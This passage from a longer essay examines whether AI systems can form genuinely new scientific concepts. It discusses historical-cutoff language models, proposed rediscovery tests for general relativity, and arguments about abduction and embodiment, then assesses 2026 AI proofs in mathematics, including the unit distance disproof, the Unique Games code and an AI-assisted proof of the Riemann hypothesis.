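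The history of physics supports her on this point. Heisenberg kept the classical equation of motion and still changed what a physical state is, and Planck began with ordinary vibrating charges. SciNet received only Earth-centred angles and arrived at Sun-centred ones. Starting from old concepts therefore does not rule out reaching new ones, for people or for networks. But the designers' choices can make one concept far easier to find than another, as they did with the ellipses and forces.

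Ratti's point about interpretation is harder to answer. SciNet's two numbers became a theory of the solar system only when researchers who already knew Copernicus's theory recognised them. In a 2022 paper that Champion discusses, Boge argued that a network might prompt a radical change of concepts, but that in a field with little theory someone with unusual ideas would have to make the connection. Champion replies that what matters for science is what people and machines learn together. That is a reasonable way to judge scientific progress, but it leaves open whether the network had the new concept before anyone understood it.

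### Concepts that people do not recognise

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' body language. Neural networks sometimes pass tests by similarly relying on an irrelevant clue. Boge is more interested in the opposite case, which he calls the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". A network may succeed because it has found a real regularity for which nobody yet has a concept. It could make excellent predictions without being able to explain what it had found.

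But a variable that people don't recognise may not correspond to anything real. Votsis, in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, notes that scientists often introduce a new concept as the unseen cause of something they observe. Astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unknown planet, and they found Neptune. They explained the drift of Mercury's orbit in the same way and named the planet Vulcan, but it does not exist. Fitting the original data doesn't show whether a network's unfamiliar variable is real, as Neptune was, but testing the variable under new conditions might.

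There is little direct evidence yet of such concepts in language models. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, writes that AI systems can develop and use abstract concepts that are not immediately clear to people, and cites a 2026 paper by Keshav Ramji and colleagues, *Thinking Without Words*. That paper presents a way to make a model's reasoning more efficient by replacing ordinary written steps with an unfamiliar code. The code is hard to follow, but it could be shorthand for familiar ideas, so its obscurity is not evidence of a new concept.

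*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which language models explained invented words in ordinary language, even when the meanings were unfamiliar to people. In the paper's own tests, models had to follow the rules of made-up languages, and familiar patterns still strongly constrained them. Tasks became harder as the required text departed further from normal spelling, punctuation and word boundaries, and some models showed no sign of following the rules.

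If models can put unfamiliar concepts into words, researchers may not need to guess which concepts to probe for. They would still have to check the explanations, since a model's description of its own workings can be fluent but wrong. They could use Schut and colleagues' test, giving the explanation to another model and seeing whether that model can then do something it couldn't before.

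## Tests on models that have not seen the discovery

A language model can explain general relativity because its training data contain many explanations of it. To find out whether a model could have reached the theory by itself, researchers have to exclude the theory from that data. In a talk at the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a system on nothing later than 1911 and seeing whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (transcript, IISc, *Fireside Chat*, 2026). He thought this would be a true test of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as having every cognitive ability that people have. He expected it to take a few more years.

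A more detailed proposal from May 2026, the Einstein Test, tries to rule out cheating and hints:

1. Developers submit the system's design and training method.
2. Experts then choose a historical breakthrough and assemble the knowledge that preceded it.
3. The testers describe the unsolved problems of the time, without drawing attention to the clue that later turned out to matter.
4. The system may ask for experiments. It gets the results if people at the time could have obtained them.
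5. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The experiments so far have been much simpler. Researchers train a language model only on text from before a chosen date (a *historical-cutoff model*) and ask it questions.

### Machina Mirabilis

The independent researcher Michael Hla trained the model Machina Mirabilis on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. The model has 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. He wanted to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and special and general relativity.

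One of his problems was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light comes in Planck's energy portions, which get larger only as the frequency rises. 张 reports that one answer from Hla's model suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. But the model did not develop the idea, and it failed on most of the problems. Its answers usually imitated the language of old physics texts but showed no grasp of how the phenomena were related.

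Even the idea of pulses may not have been original. In the 1890s the physicist George Stokes proposed that X-rays were a rapid succession of independent pulses, so the model could have read something similar and applied it to ordinary light. That would still be a sensible recombination, but the model's proposal lacks the link between energy and frequency that made Einstein's idea useful.

Some of Hla's prompts listed five assumptions of classical physics and asked which one fails, so a random guess would be right one time in five. Physicists before 1905 had no such list, and part of Einstein's achievement was to notice that "time is the same for everyone" was an assumption at all. For general relativity, Hla also supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, which contains the theory's central physical idea.

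The training method is another possible source of help, because a modern language model judged the answers. The model being trained produces several answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A judge trained on modern physics may give higher scores to answers that resemble descriptions of photons, so the model could learn some modern physics without reading any modern text. If the judge gives each answer one of five scores, each score can carry up to 2.3 bits of information, and a thousand scores could in principle convey as much as a page of English.

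*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) raises a more general form of this worry. People who design a rediscovery test know what they are looking for, and that knowledge can influence how they represent the data or analyse the results, even if they try to avoid it.

The failures are just as hard to interpret. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and Hla had fewer than seven. A model this small might be unable to follow the derivation of special relativity even if given a textbook, in which case we would learn little about invention from its failure to invent the theory.

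### talkie and its modern twin

With a larger model, researchers can separate some of these causes. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation.

On standard tests, talkie scored lower than its twin. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from the subjects the old texts cover and from the software that transcribed the scanned pages, which often produces garbled text. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on such text reached only 30% of the performance of one trained with the same amount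 of computation on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Equations are probably transcribed less accurately than ordinary sentences, because the older software has trouble with complex layouts. The training data for a model meant to extend the physics of its time may therefore contain little of that physics in readable form.

Keeping later knowledge out was also difficult. Old books can have modern introductions or footnotes, and modern books can have the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but talkie could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. According to 张, it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

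One test of talkie's knowledge measured how well it predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, so it seems to lack most later knowledge. But an average over thousands of events can't show whether the training data included an article about a particular discovery, and one clear article might be enough for talkie to learn it.

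talkie's cutoff comes just before Gödel published his 1931 theorem and more than five years before Turing's paper on computable numbers. Levine and colleagues picture Turing's paper as a discovery that such a model might be asked to make, but they report no attempt. The test would need careful wording. Hilbert and Ackermann posed the decision problem in German, and talkie read mostly English, so somebody would have to explain the problem to it. The explanation would have to avoid pointing out that "procedure" lacks an exact definition, since noticing this was a large part of the solution.

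The closest test they ran was on programming. They showed talkie a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones. In one case, the example program encoded a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the program that decodes it. It correctly copied the example and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. All of its successes were one-line programs or small changes like this, and the modern twin did far better. Learning to reverse a procedure from an example is impressive for a model that has never read about digital computers, but it falls far short of asking what all procedures have in common.

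Other historical-cutoff models have appeared since the start of 2026. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) mentions several, including TypewriterLM, whose name gives a cutoff of 1913, which would suit a version of Hassabis's test. Constantin's own model has 340 million parameters and cost about $80 to make. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would still be far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so we could learn little from its failures about what a stronger learner could do with the same knowledge.

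### Disguising a known discovery

Another approach is to test a modern model without revealing which discovery the question is about. *AInstein*, a workshop abstract by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, proposes recasting landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, but reports no results.

The same team's full study, *AInstein* by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025), instead used 1,214 machine-learning papers from a leading conference, all later than the knowledge cutoffs of the models it tested. One model turned each paper's summary into a description of the problem without the solution. Another then proposed a solution and revised it in response to criticism. A third model judged that more than 70% of the proposals would work, but that fewer than 19% matched the published solution. In a separate comparison, 20 researchers judged whether a model's proposal or the published one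 better solved the problem, without knowing who had written either. When they had a preference, they chose the model's proposal 73.5% of the time.

The researchers judged written proposals without running the methods, so some of the methods might not work in practice. The models also did poorly when a solution required an analogy from a distant field. Most engineering problems have many solutions, though, so the low match rate doesn't by itself mean the models failed. A test based on general relativity is different because the target is one specific theory. Passing it would also require a change in basic concepts, and most machine-learning papers don't require one.

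Disguising a discovery can also fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a language model with 20 billion parameters pairs of explanations from scientific disputes and asked which one reinterpreted the existing concepts. One pair explained why distant exploding stars looked too faint, either because dust dimmed their light or because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The model saw each pair with the real names, with every name replaced, and with the names replaced and the statistics on how well each explanation fit removed. Random guessing would be right half the time.

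| Dispute | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark energy or dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented disputes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model did well with the real names but no better than chance overall without them, even though it only had to choose between two finished explanations. Relativity is the exception because the expression $1/\sqrt{1 - v^2}$ is recognizable even when the variables are renamed. The discovery people most want to use as a test is therefore one of the hardest to disguise. However, the comparison has only twelve trials per dispute in each condition, and larger models might judge unfamiliar explanations better.

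### How general relativity was found

What a test of this kind measures also depends on which steps of the discovery it leaves to the model. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 did not cover gravity, and he wanted to extend it to accelerating observers. In 1907 he realised that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Newton's mechanics describes the fall by

$$m_i\, a = m_g\, g$$

Here $m_i$ is the inertial mass, which resists acceleration; $m_g$ is the gravitational mass, on which gravity pulls; $a$ is the acceleration; and $g$ is the strength of gravity. If the two masses are equal, they cancel, and everything falls with the same acceleration. Experiments had confirmed the equality to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory did not explain it.

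Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed lift that accelerates upwards through empty space. When the physicist lets go of two objects, the floor reaches both at the same moment, so they seem to fall together. From inside the lift, the physicist cannot tell this from standing still on Earth. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration are physically equivalent. This *equivalence principle* also implies that gravity bends light. A ray that crosses the accelerating lift hits the far wall slightly lower than it started, so the same must happen in a lift at rest on Earth. In a lift three metres wide, the drop is about a third of the width of a proton, so no one could have noticed the effect first and then looked for a theory to explain it.

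In 1912 Einstein realised that he needed the mathematics of curved space, and his friend Marcel Grossmann introduced him to the work that had grown out of Riemann's lecture. They came close to the final equations within months, but they rejected them because they believed, wrongly, that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. The theory they published in 1913 gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. Einstein returned to the earlier approach in 1915 and presented four papers in four weeks that November, ending with

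$$R_{ik} - \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_{ik} R = -\kappa\, T_{ik}$$

The left-hand side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right-hand side the matter and energy that cause it.

These dates create two problems for Hassabis's proposal. First, Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 could already have learned it. The model would then have to find the right mathematics for an idea somebody else had supplied. Second, if the model produced Einstein and Grossmann's 1913 theory, it would fail the Einstein Test, because that theory is not equivalent to the 1915 one. A fair scoring system would have to give credit for a wrong theory built from mostly the right concepts.

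### The argument that language models can't jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues from this history that current language models could not have invented general relativity. His argument depends on distinguishing three kinds of inference. *Induction* finds a general rule in many examples, *deduction* works out what follows from given premises, and *abduction*, in Peirce's sense, creates hypotheses.

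Zahavy says induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's law already fitted nearly all the data. Astronomers expected an undiscovered planet to account for the drift in Mercury's orbit. A system that improves by reducing its errors would have had hardly any to reduce, and would more likely have added the planet than revised its theory of space. Deduction could not have produced general relativity either, because the equivalence principle was one of the theory's premises. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive the equations from Einstein's premises, but he doesn't think it could come up with the premises.

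The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports that, according to Zahavy, language models can do ordinary abduction, such as choosing the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms. He says they can't do *manipulative abduction*, in which a thinker experiments with an imagined situation and invents a cause that nobody has put into words. In his view, Einstein could do this because he knew from experience what falling and accelerating feel like, whereas a language model has only text. Zahavy therefore recommends giving AI systems simulated worlds with consistent physical laws, where they can intervene, for example by cutting a lift's cable, and see what happens.

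Zahavy's case against simple data fitting is convincing, and it agrees with the orbital-mechanics study, in which a network predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. But a learner could also find a problem with a theory without new measurements. For example, gravity acts instantly at any distance in Newton's theory, while special relativity rules out any influence faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI might notice this contradiction, but objects that it might still not know how to resolve it.

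*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) tries to set a mathematical limit on discovery. Suppose a million candidate statements are missing from a model's training data, and ten of them are true. If the data give no clue which ones, each has a one in 100,000 chance of being true. However the model spreads its confidence over them, the expected share on true statements is at most one part in 100,000. In general, this expected share can't exceed the probability that the most likely missing statement is true. The paper assumes that true statements are extremely rare and that no missing statement is much more likely than the others, so the limit is tiny.

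The limit depends mostly on the second assumption. If the data made one missing statement 90% likely, the limit would be 90%. Einstein's evidence favoured some ideas over others, since the equality of inertial and gravitational mass would be a remarkable coincidence if gravity and acceleration were unrelated. The theorem therefore describes learners that cannot tell good guesses from bad ones, and it does not show whether language models are like that.

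### Whether a scientist needs a body

The weakest part of Zahavy's argument is the step from abduction to physical experience. In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) argues that a good diagram or notation can take the place of physical experience by making a hidden structure easy to see. In his example, an AI model used a figure about the lasting effects of gravitational waves to propose that the mathematics behind it was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map matter from distorted images of galaxies, then verified the match. Farmer calls this *identity abduction*, the discovery that two separately developed structures are the same.

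If Farmer is right about this case, it refutes the claim that every scientific hypothesis requires a body, which is all he claims for it. The equivalence principle has a similar form, because it identifies gravity with acceleration. However, the AI matched two structures that already existed. Einstein's identification led to a theory that his existing physics could not accommodate, and Farmer's example has no similar second step.

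Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, also distinguish being connected to the world from having a body, and argue that a software agent in a digital environment could have the connection without the body. In another reply, Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a different route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, assumed that a massless particle of a certain kind carries gravity, and derived the rest largely by deduction. This route doesn't require anyone to imagine a lift, but it relies on quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1915, and Feynman knew which equations he was trying to reach.

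*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) uses Planck's energy quanta as its counterexample. Planck reached them through mathematics, without imagining any bodily experience. Balani and Panda say he acted because classical physics made an intolerable error, predicting that a hot body would radiate infinite energy. This history is doubtful, because Planck was trying to derive a formula that already worked, and physicists began to speak of an "ultraviolet catastrophe" only in 1911. The counterexample still holds, because his derivation was mathematical whatever his motive.

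Balani and Panda then suggest that language models lack something else. They think a system can invent a new axiom only if its errors carry a physical penalty, such as extra energy use, until it gives up the faulty rule. A language model uses about as much energy for a wrong answer as for a right one. As evidence they cite Ahmed Gamal Eldin's experiments, in which a model with 70 billion parameters scored 100% on familiar physics questions and 17% on questions far from its training data. Its uncertainty about the next word was almost the same in both cases.

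That is a weakness in a system meant to make discoveries, because it has to notice when its theory has stopped working. But the remedy need not involve energy. There is no evidence that Planck's brain used more energy on less accurate radiation laws, and software can penalise errors without changing its electricity use. A model's uncertainty about the next word is also a poor measure of its confidence in a theory. A more direct test would be to give a model its own failed predictions and see whether it revises the right assumption.

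### Three categories of discovery in physics

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, compare what AI has contributed to physics with what people have. They sort discoveries into three rough categories:

| Category | Examples from people | Examples from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: a new solution, prediction or device | Transistors | Predicting protein shapes and the weather |
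| B: a new equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Standard Model of particle physics | A formula for how concentrated dark matter is |
| C: a new principle or mathematical framework | Calculus, general relativity | None as of July 2026 |

They think the hard part is judging which of many new ideas deserve years of work. They do not blame a lack of creativity, since AI systems have already made unexpected moves in games and produced surprising results in mathematics. Scientists rarely write down how they judge which ideas to pursue, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes language models towards answers most people would find reasonable, whereas an idea like Einstein's looks wrong to most experts at first. He kept working on general relativity for eight years, including two with the wrong equations.

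The empty entry is weaker evidence than it looks, because people very rarely produce discoveries of the third kind. Thousands of able physicists have spent recent decades looking for a successor to the present theories without an accepted result, and capable AI systems have existed for only a few years. Shalyt and colleagues consider the possibility that the obstacle is physics itself, because the remaining theories may be too complicated or impossible to test. They suggest testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws, where a simple answer is known to exist.

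Benchmarks of this kind already exist. NewtonBench contains 324 tasks based on altered versions of known laws, and *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) also scores whether a model understands the concepts behind the motion it predicts. Altering a law prevents a model from reciting it, but a world in which gravity weakens with the cube of the distance requires only a new formula, which belongs in category B. To test for category C, the designers would have to invent a framework missing from the model's training data and build a world that makes sense only in terms of it.

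## New concepts in AI mathematics

Researchers can test an AI on the thousands of unanswered questions in mathematics, so they don't need to build an artificial world for the test. A computer can also check a proof written in Lean, a programming language made for that purpose. In 2026, AI systems settled several questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. But a correct proof may combine only familiar ideas, so its correctness doesn't show that it contains a new concept.

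### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be one unit apart. In a square grid with one-unit spacing, each point far from the edge has four partners at that distance. It has 16 partners at a distance of $\sqrt{65}$, because 65 is both $1^2 + 8^2$ and $4^2 + 7^2$, and each combination of steps can be taken in eight ways. Shrinking the grid until $\sqrt{65}$ becomes one unit therefore gives about four times as many pairs. Larger grids allow still more partners per point, but the number grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, and this became what The Algorithmic Bridge calls the "consensus belief among mathematicians".

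In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted the conjecture by constructing sets of points with about $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that $\varepsilon$ was about $10^{-38}$. If constant factors are ignored, $n^\varepsilon$ reaches ten only when there are $10^{10^{38}}$ points. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised $\varepsilon$ to about 0.014, which reduces the number of points needed to roughly $10^{71}$. The best proven upper limit is about $n^{4/3}$ pairs, so further improvement may be possible.

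Each grid point corresponds to a complex number $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. The model obtained its result by replacing these numbers with much larger number systems from algebraic number theory, a field that most people working on the problem had no reason to consult. These systems form an infinite tower, each containing the one before, and their integers do not become more thinly spread per dimension as the systems grow.

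*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by nine mathematicians including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers, simplifies and generalises the proof. The Decoder quotes Gowers as saying that he would have recommended it to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, said that it brought nothing fundamentally new on the geometric side. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, vzocca argues that the proof was original only in how it combined existing techniques. 张 reports a more generous view from Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the study of orbits and forces. Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, although it drew on ideas already in the literature.

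This looks like recombination, perhaps with a few minor new primitives. A second AI system's result supports that reading. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access, and the model arrived at the same central design after 15 rounds of exploration. If its training data didn't include the May proof, at least two systems trained on the older literature could find the idea.

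### A code with a noise test

The *Unique Games Conjecture*, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns equations such as $x_1 - x_2 = 3$, where the unknowns are hours on a clock. If $x_1 - x_2 = 3$ and $x_2 - x_3 = 4$, then $x_1 - x_3$ must be 7, so a third equation that makes it 8 cannot also hold. When all the equations can hold together, they are easy to solve, because choosing a value for one unknown determines the others connected to it. Khot conjectured that when only 99% can hold together, satisfying even 1% is NP-hard if the clock has enough hours. A fast method for doing so would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

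Researchers have fast methods that find approximate solutions to many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. If the conjecture is true, doing even slightly better than these methods is NP-hard.

An AI proof that OpenAI released in October turns any logic puzzle of a certain kind into a system of equations. If the puzzle has a solution, almost all of the equations can be satisfied at once, and if it doesn't, almost none can. The unknowns are the entries of a huge table that is supposed to encode a solution to the puzzle, and each equation checks one entry against another. A table that encodes a real solution should pass almost every check, and the difficulty is making every other table fail.

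*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of new tools in OpenAI's October proofs, describes the central construction as a rule that turns a long string of bits into a short one, together with a recipe for randomly changing the long string. The changes hardly ever affect the short string, but any large enough family of parity checks (tests of whether certain bits contain an odd number of ones) detects them at least one time in eight.

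A majority vote roughly illustrates how this is possible. Flipping one of 101 random bits changes the majority only about 8% of the time, but always changes the parity of the whole string. Majority alone would not be enough, since the parity of just a few of the bits would usually stay the same after the flip. The AI's rule is more elaborate and avoids this weakness.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the night of the release, she called the construction "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and "some alien craziness", in messages that her husband, Aaronson (2026), quoted in *Podcast about the Topic*. She then spent weeks studying the proof with Khot and other specialists, with the help of an AI model. By the end of October, she called the innovation "Hadamard with a noise test". Noise tests and the Hadamard code, which lists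 the parity of every possible group of bits in a message, are both decades old.

The new name makes the construction sound less alien, but Moshkovitz still described it as new. *What the Machine Invented* traces the construction's origins in more detail. In 2018, Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose, but could not fit them into a complete proof. The AI kept the simpler test and changed the noise, and an existing theorem then applied without modification.

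This is the clearest new primitive among the 2026 results. Its definition takes only a few lines in the old vocabulary, yet specialists who had spent years on the problem hadn't thought of it. Moshkovitz also finds two smaller ingredients interesting in their own right, including a quadratic formula that behaves "like a linear". No one knows whether the code will help with anything besides the Unique Games Conjecture.

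### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the usual way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A larger matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 matrix whose entries are blocks, so the saving repeats at every scale. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, Strassen's method needs about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. For n-by-n matrices, the number of multiplications grows like $n^{2.81}$ rather than $n^3$. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the smallest power that any method can approach.

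Decades of work had lowered the known upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication to about 2.37. In October, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4. The proof starts from shortcuts for multiplying polynomials. Multiplying $a + bx$ by $c + dx$ term by term takes four products, $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$. But the answer needs $ad$ and $bc$ only as a sum, which equals $(a+b)(c+d) - ac - bd$, so three products are enough. The AI found a way to use larger shortcuts of this kind to multiply matrices.

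The original proof relied on a theory that Strassen published in 1988 for comparing calculations of this type. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) credits the proof with new ideas. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a central one, a "separation principle" for calculations made up of blocks that share one factor. Its version of the proof keeps this principle but does not need the numerical invariants central to Strassen's theory. The original proof showed that fast methods exist but did not construct any. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit method, though it would be far too slow for any matrix used in practice.

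The separation principle is thus a new primitive inside an old framework. It is also the best example so far of people taking up an AI's idea, since researchers reworked the proof in several ways within about five weeks. But their papers all deal with the same problem or closely related ones, such as multiplying non-square matrices. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* proves that the ingredients it uses can't lower the exponent below 9/4.

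### The Riemann hypothesis

There are about 37.6 billion prime numbers below a trillion, and the standard formula for estimating this count is off by only about 38,000. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann, whose general notion of space had changed geometry, proposed a hypothesis that would limit such errors for all numbers, however large. At a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million. He stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose important zeros, he proposed, all lie on a single line.

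OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had expected that even this would require new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the AI instead found hidden connections between old ones. Specialists who had studied the argument saw it as recombination. Alexander Dunn, who had helped develop some of the techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

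Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then proved the full hypothesis with the company's model Claude on 20 November, and released about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisations responsible for Lean and its main library confirmed the proof the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

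Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* reports that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. Zador compared it with four other proofs in Lean by sorting their files into 35 fields. The Riemann proof drew on 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. This also suggests recombination on a very large scale. But Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, sorted the files automatically by name and content, and such a long proof has more opportunities to draw on other fields.

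It is too early to judge this proof's concepts. A Lean proof contains definitions as well as theorems, and nobody has read these 17 million lines to see which definitions matter most to the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". One of those definitions could be as useful as the Unique Games code without anyone having noticed.

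### Answering a question and changing it

In all four cases, people had written down the question before the AI began. Aaronson reports that OpenAI gave its model one attempt of about three hours at each of about 4,000 open problems, and that it solved roughly one in ten. The solved problems are therefore a biased sample, since problems that can be solved in a short attempt may be the ones that least need new concepts. For example, the October release contained no proof that P and NP are different, the most famous open problem in computer science.

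In the three historical revolutions, the question had to change. Geometers who had been trying to prove the parallel postulate began to ask which geometry describes physical space. Physicists stopped asking what path an electron takes inside an atom. Even if Lean had existed in 1930, nobody could have used it to state that no procedure solves the decision problem, because "procedure" had no exact definition. A system that searches for a proof of a given statement can't begin until somebody has made the statement exact.

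The contrast is weakest for geometry. Someone could have asked an AI whether the parallel postulate follows from Euclid's other axioms, and the Poincaré disc would have been a complete answer. Like the sets of points that disproved Erdős's conjecture, the disc is a construction showing that something most experts believed is false. A question in old terms can also lead to a major new concept. Around 1830, Évariste Galois studied which equations can be solved with a formula, and his work introduced groups, which mathematicians now use almost everywhere. A proof of an old conjecture therefore may or may not contain a new concept.

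A question as written may also not match what people wanted to know. In September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time under a suitable outside force. This solves the official prize problem as written. But according to Scientific American, many experts imagined the problem without such a force, and it is unclear whether the method can work without one. Like the corridor agent's goal, the official question had two readings that nobody had needed to tell apart, and people have to decide which one matters. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also insists that the key ideas in the proof came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

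### Definitions and conjectures from machines

In the late 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR, which invented definitions and rated how interesting they were, defined the numbers that are divisible by their number of divisors. Twelve, for example, has six divisors and is divisible by six. Colton named these "refactorable numbers", and Joshua Zelinsky later proved that no three of them are consecutive, so other mathematicians were willing to work on a machine's definition. But two people had already defined the same numbers in 1990, and the idea has remained a curiosity.

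Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes modern algorithms that formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with very little human help. A program can easily produce endless true statements, so the hard part is choosing ones that other people will want to use. The 2026 ideas that others have taken up, such as the separation principle, all came from attempts to solve problems that humans had chosen.

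### Doubts from earlier in the year

Several judgements about AI mathematics from earlier in 2026 did not last long. In April, Quanta Magazine wrote that no single AI result was "a world-beating breakthrough". The unit distance result followed five weeks later, and Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof from an AI model. In the summer, Scientific American suggested that AI systems kept finding "easy" problems disguised as hard ones. This explanation is hard to defend for the Unique Games Conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had attacked directly for years.

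The mathematician Terence Tao was also too cautious. Zador recalls him saying in October that the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI, and predicting further progress by people and AIs together around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. But in March Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before, and the second may turn out to be right.

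Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* says that the systems are "mostly rehashing" techniques from the literature. The quasi-Riemann proof fits this description of where the ideas come from. The description is a much less convincing reason to expect little from the systems, because known techniques have solved problems that experts thought would require new ones. It is also too sweeping now that the Unique Games proof has introduced a new code.

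### When a construction becomes a concept

One argument for seeing the beginnings of conceptual change in these proofs is that new concepts are often introduced to solve a single problem. Heisenberg introduced his arrays to calculate the light that atoms emit, and they became part of a new theory of states only after Born and others had worked on them. The Unique Games code and the separation principle might be at a similar early stage.

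By a stricter standard, a framework counts as new only once it reorganises a field. None of the 2026 results has done that, so by this standard the AI entry in Shalyt and colleagues' table of new principles and frameworks remains empty. But Riemann's lecture on geometry would also have failed this test for years. The standard works well for historians, but it can't be used to tell a future revolution from a clever trick two months after a result appears.

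A more useful test for now is whether anyone uses the new idea to solve a different problem. This depends partly on whether people can understand it. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done so. That is too harsh on the matrix proof, which mathematicians have already simplified and extended, but it fits the Riemann proof as it stands. McBurnett quotes Tao's hope that each result will eventually be "given its right proof rather than its first proof". If a new concept emerges only during that work, it will be hard to say whether the AI already had it. The definitions may have been in the code all along, but a concept is something a learner can reuse, and so far it is mostly people who have reused these ideas.
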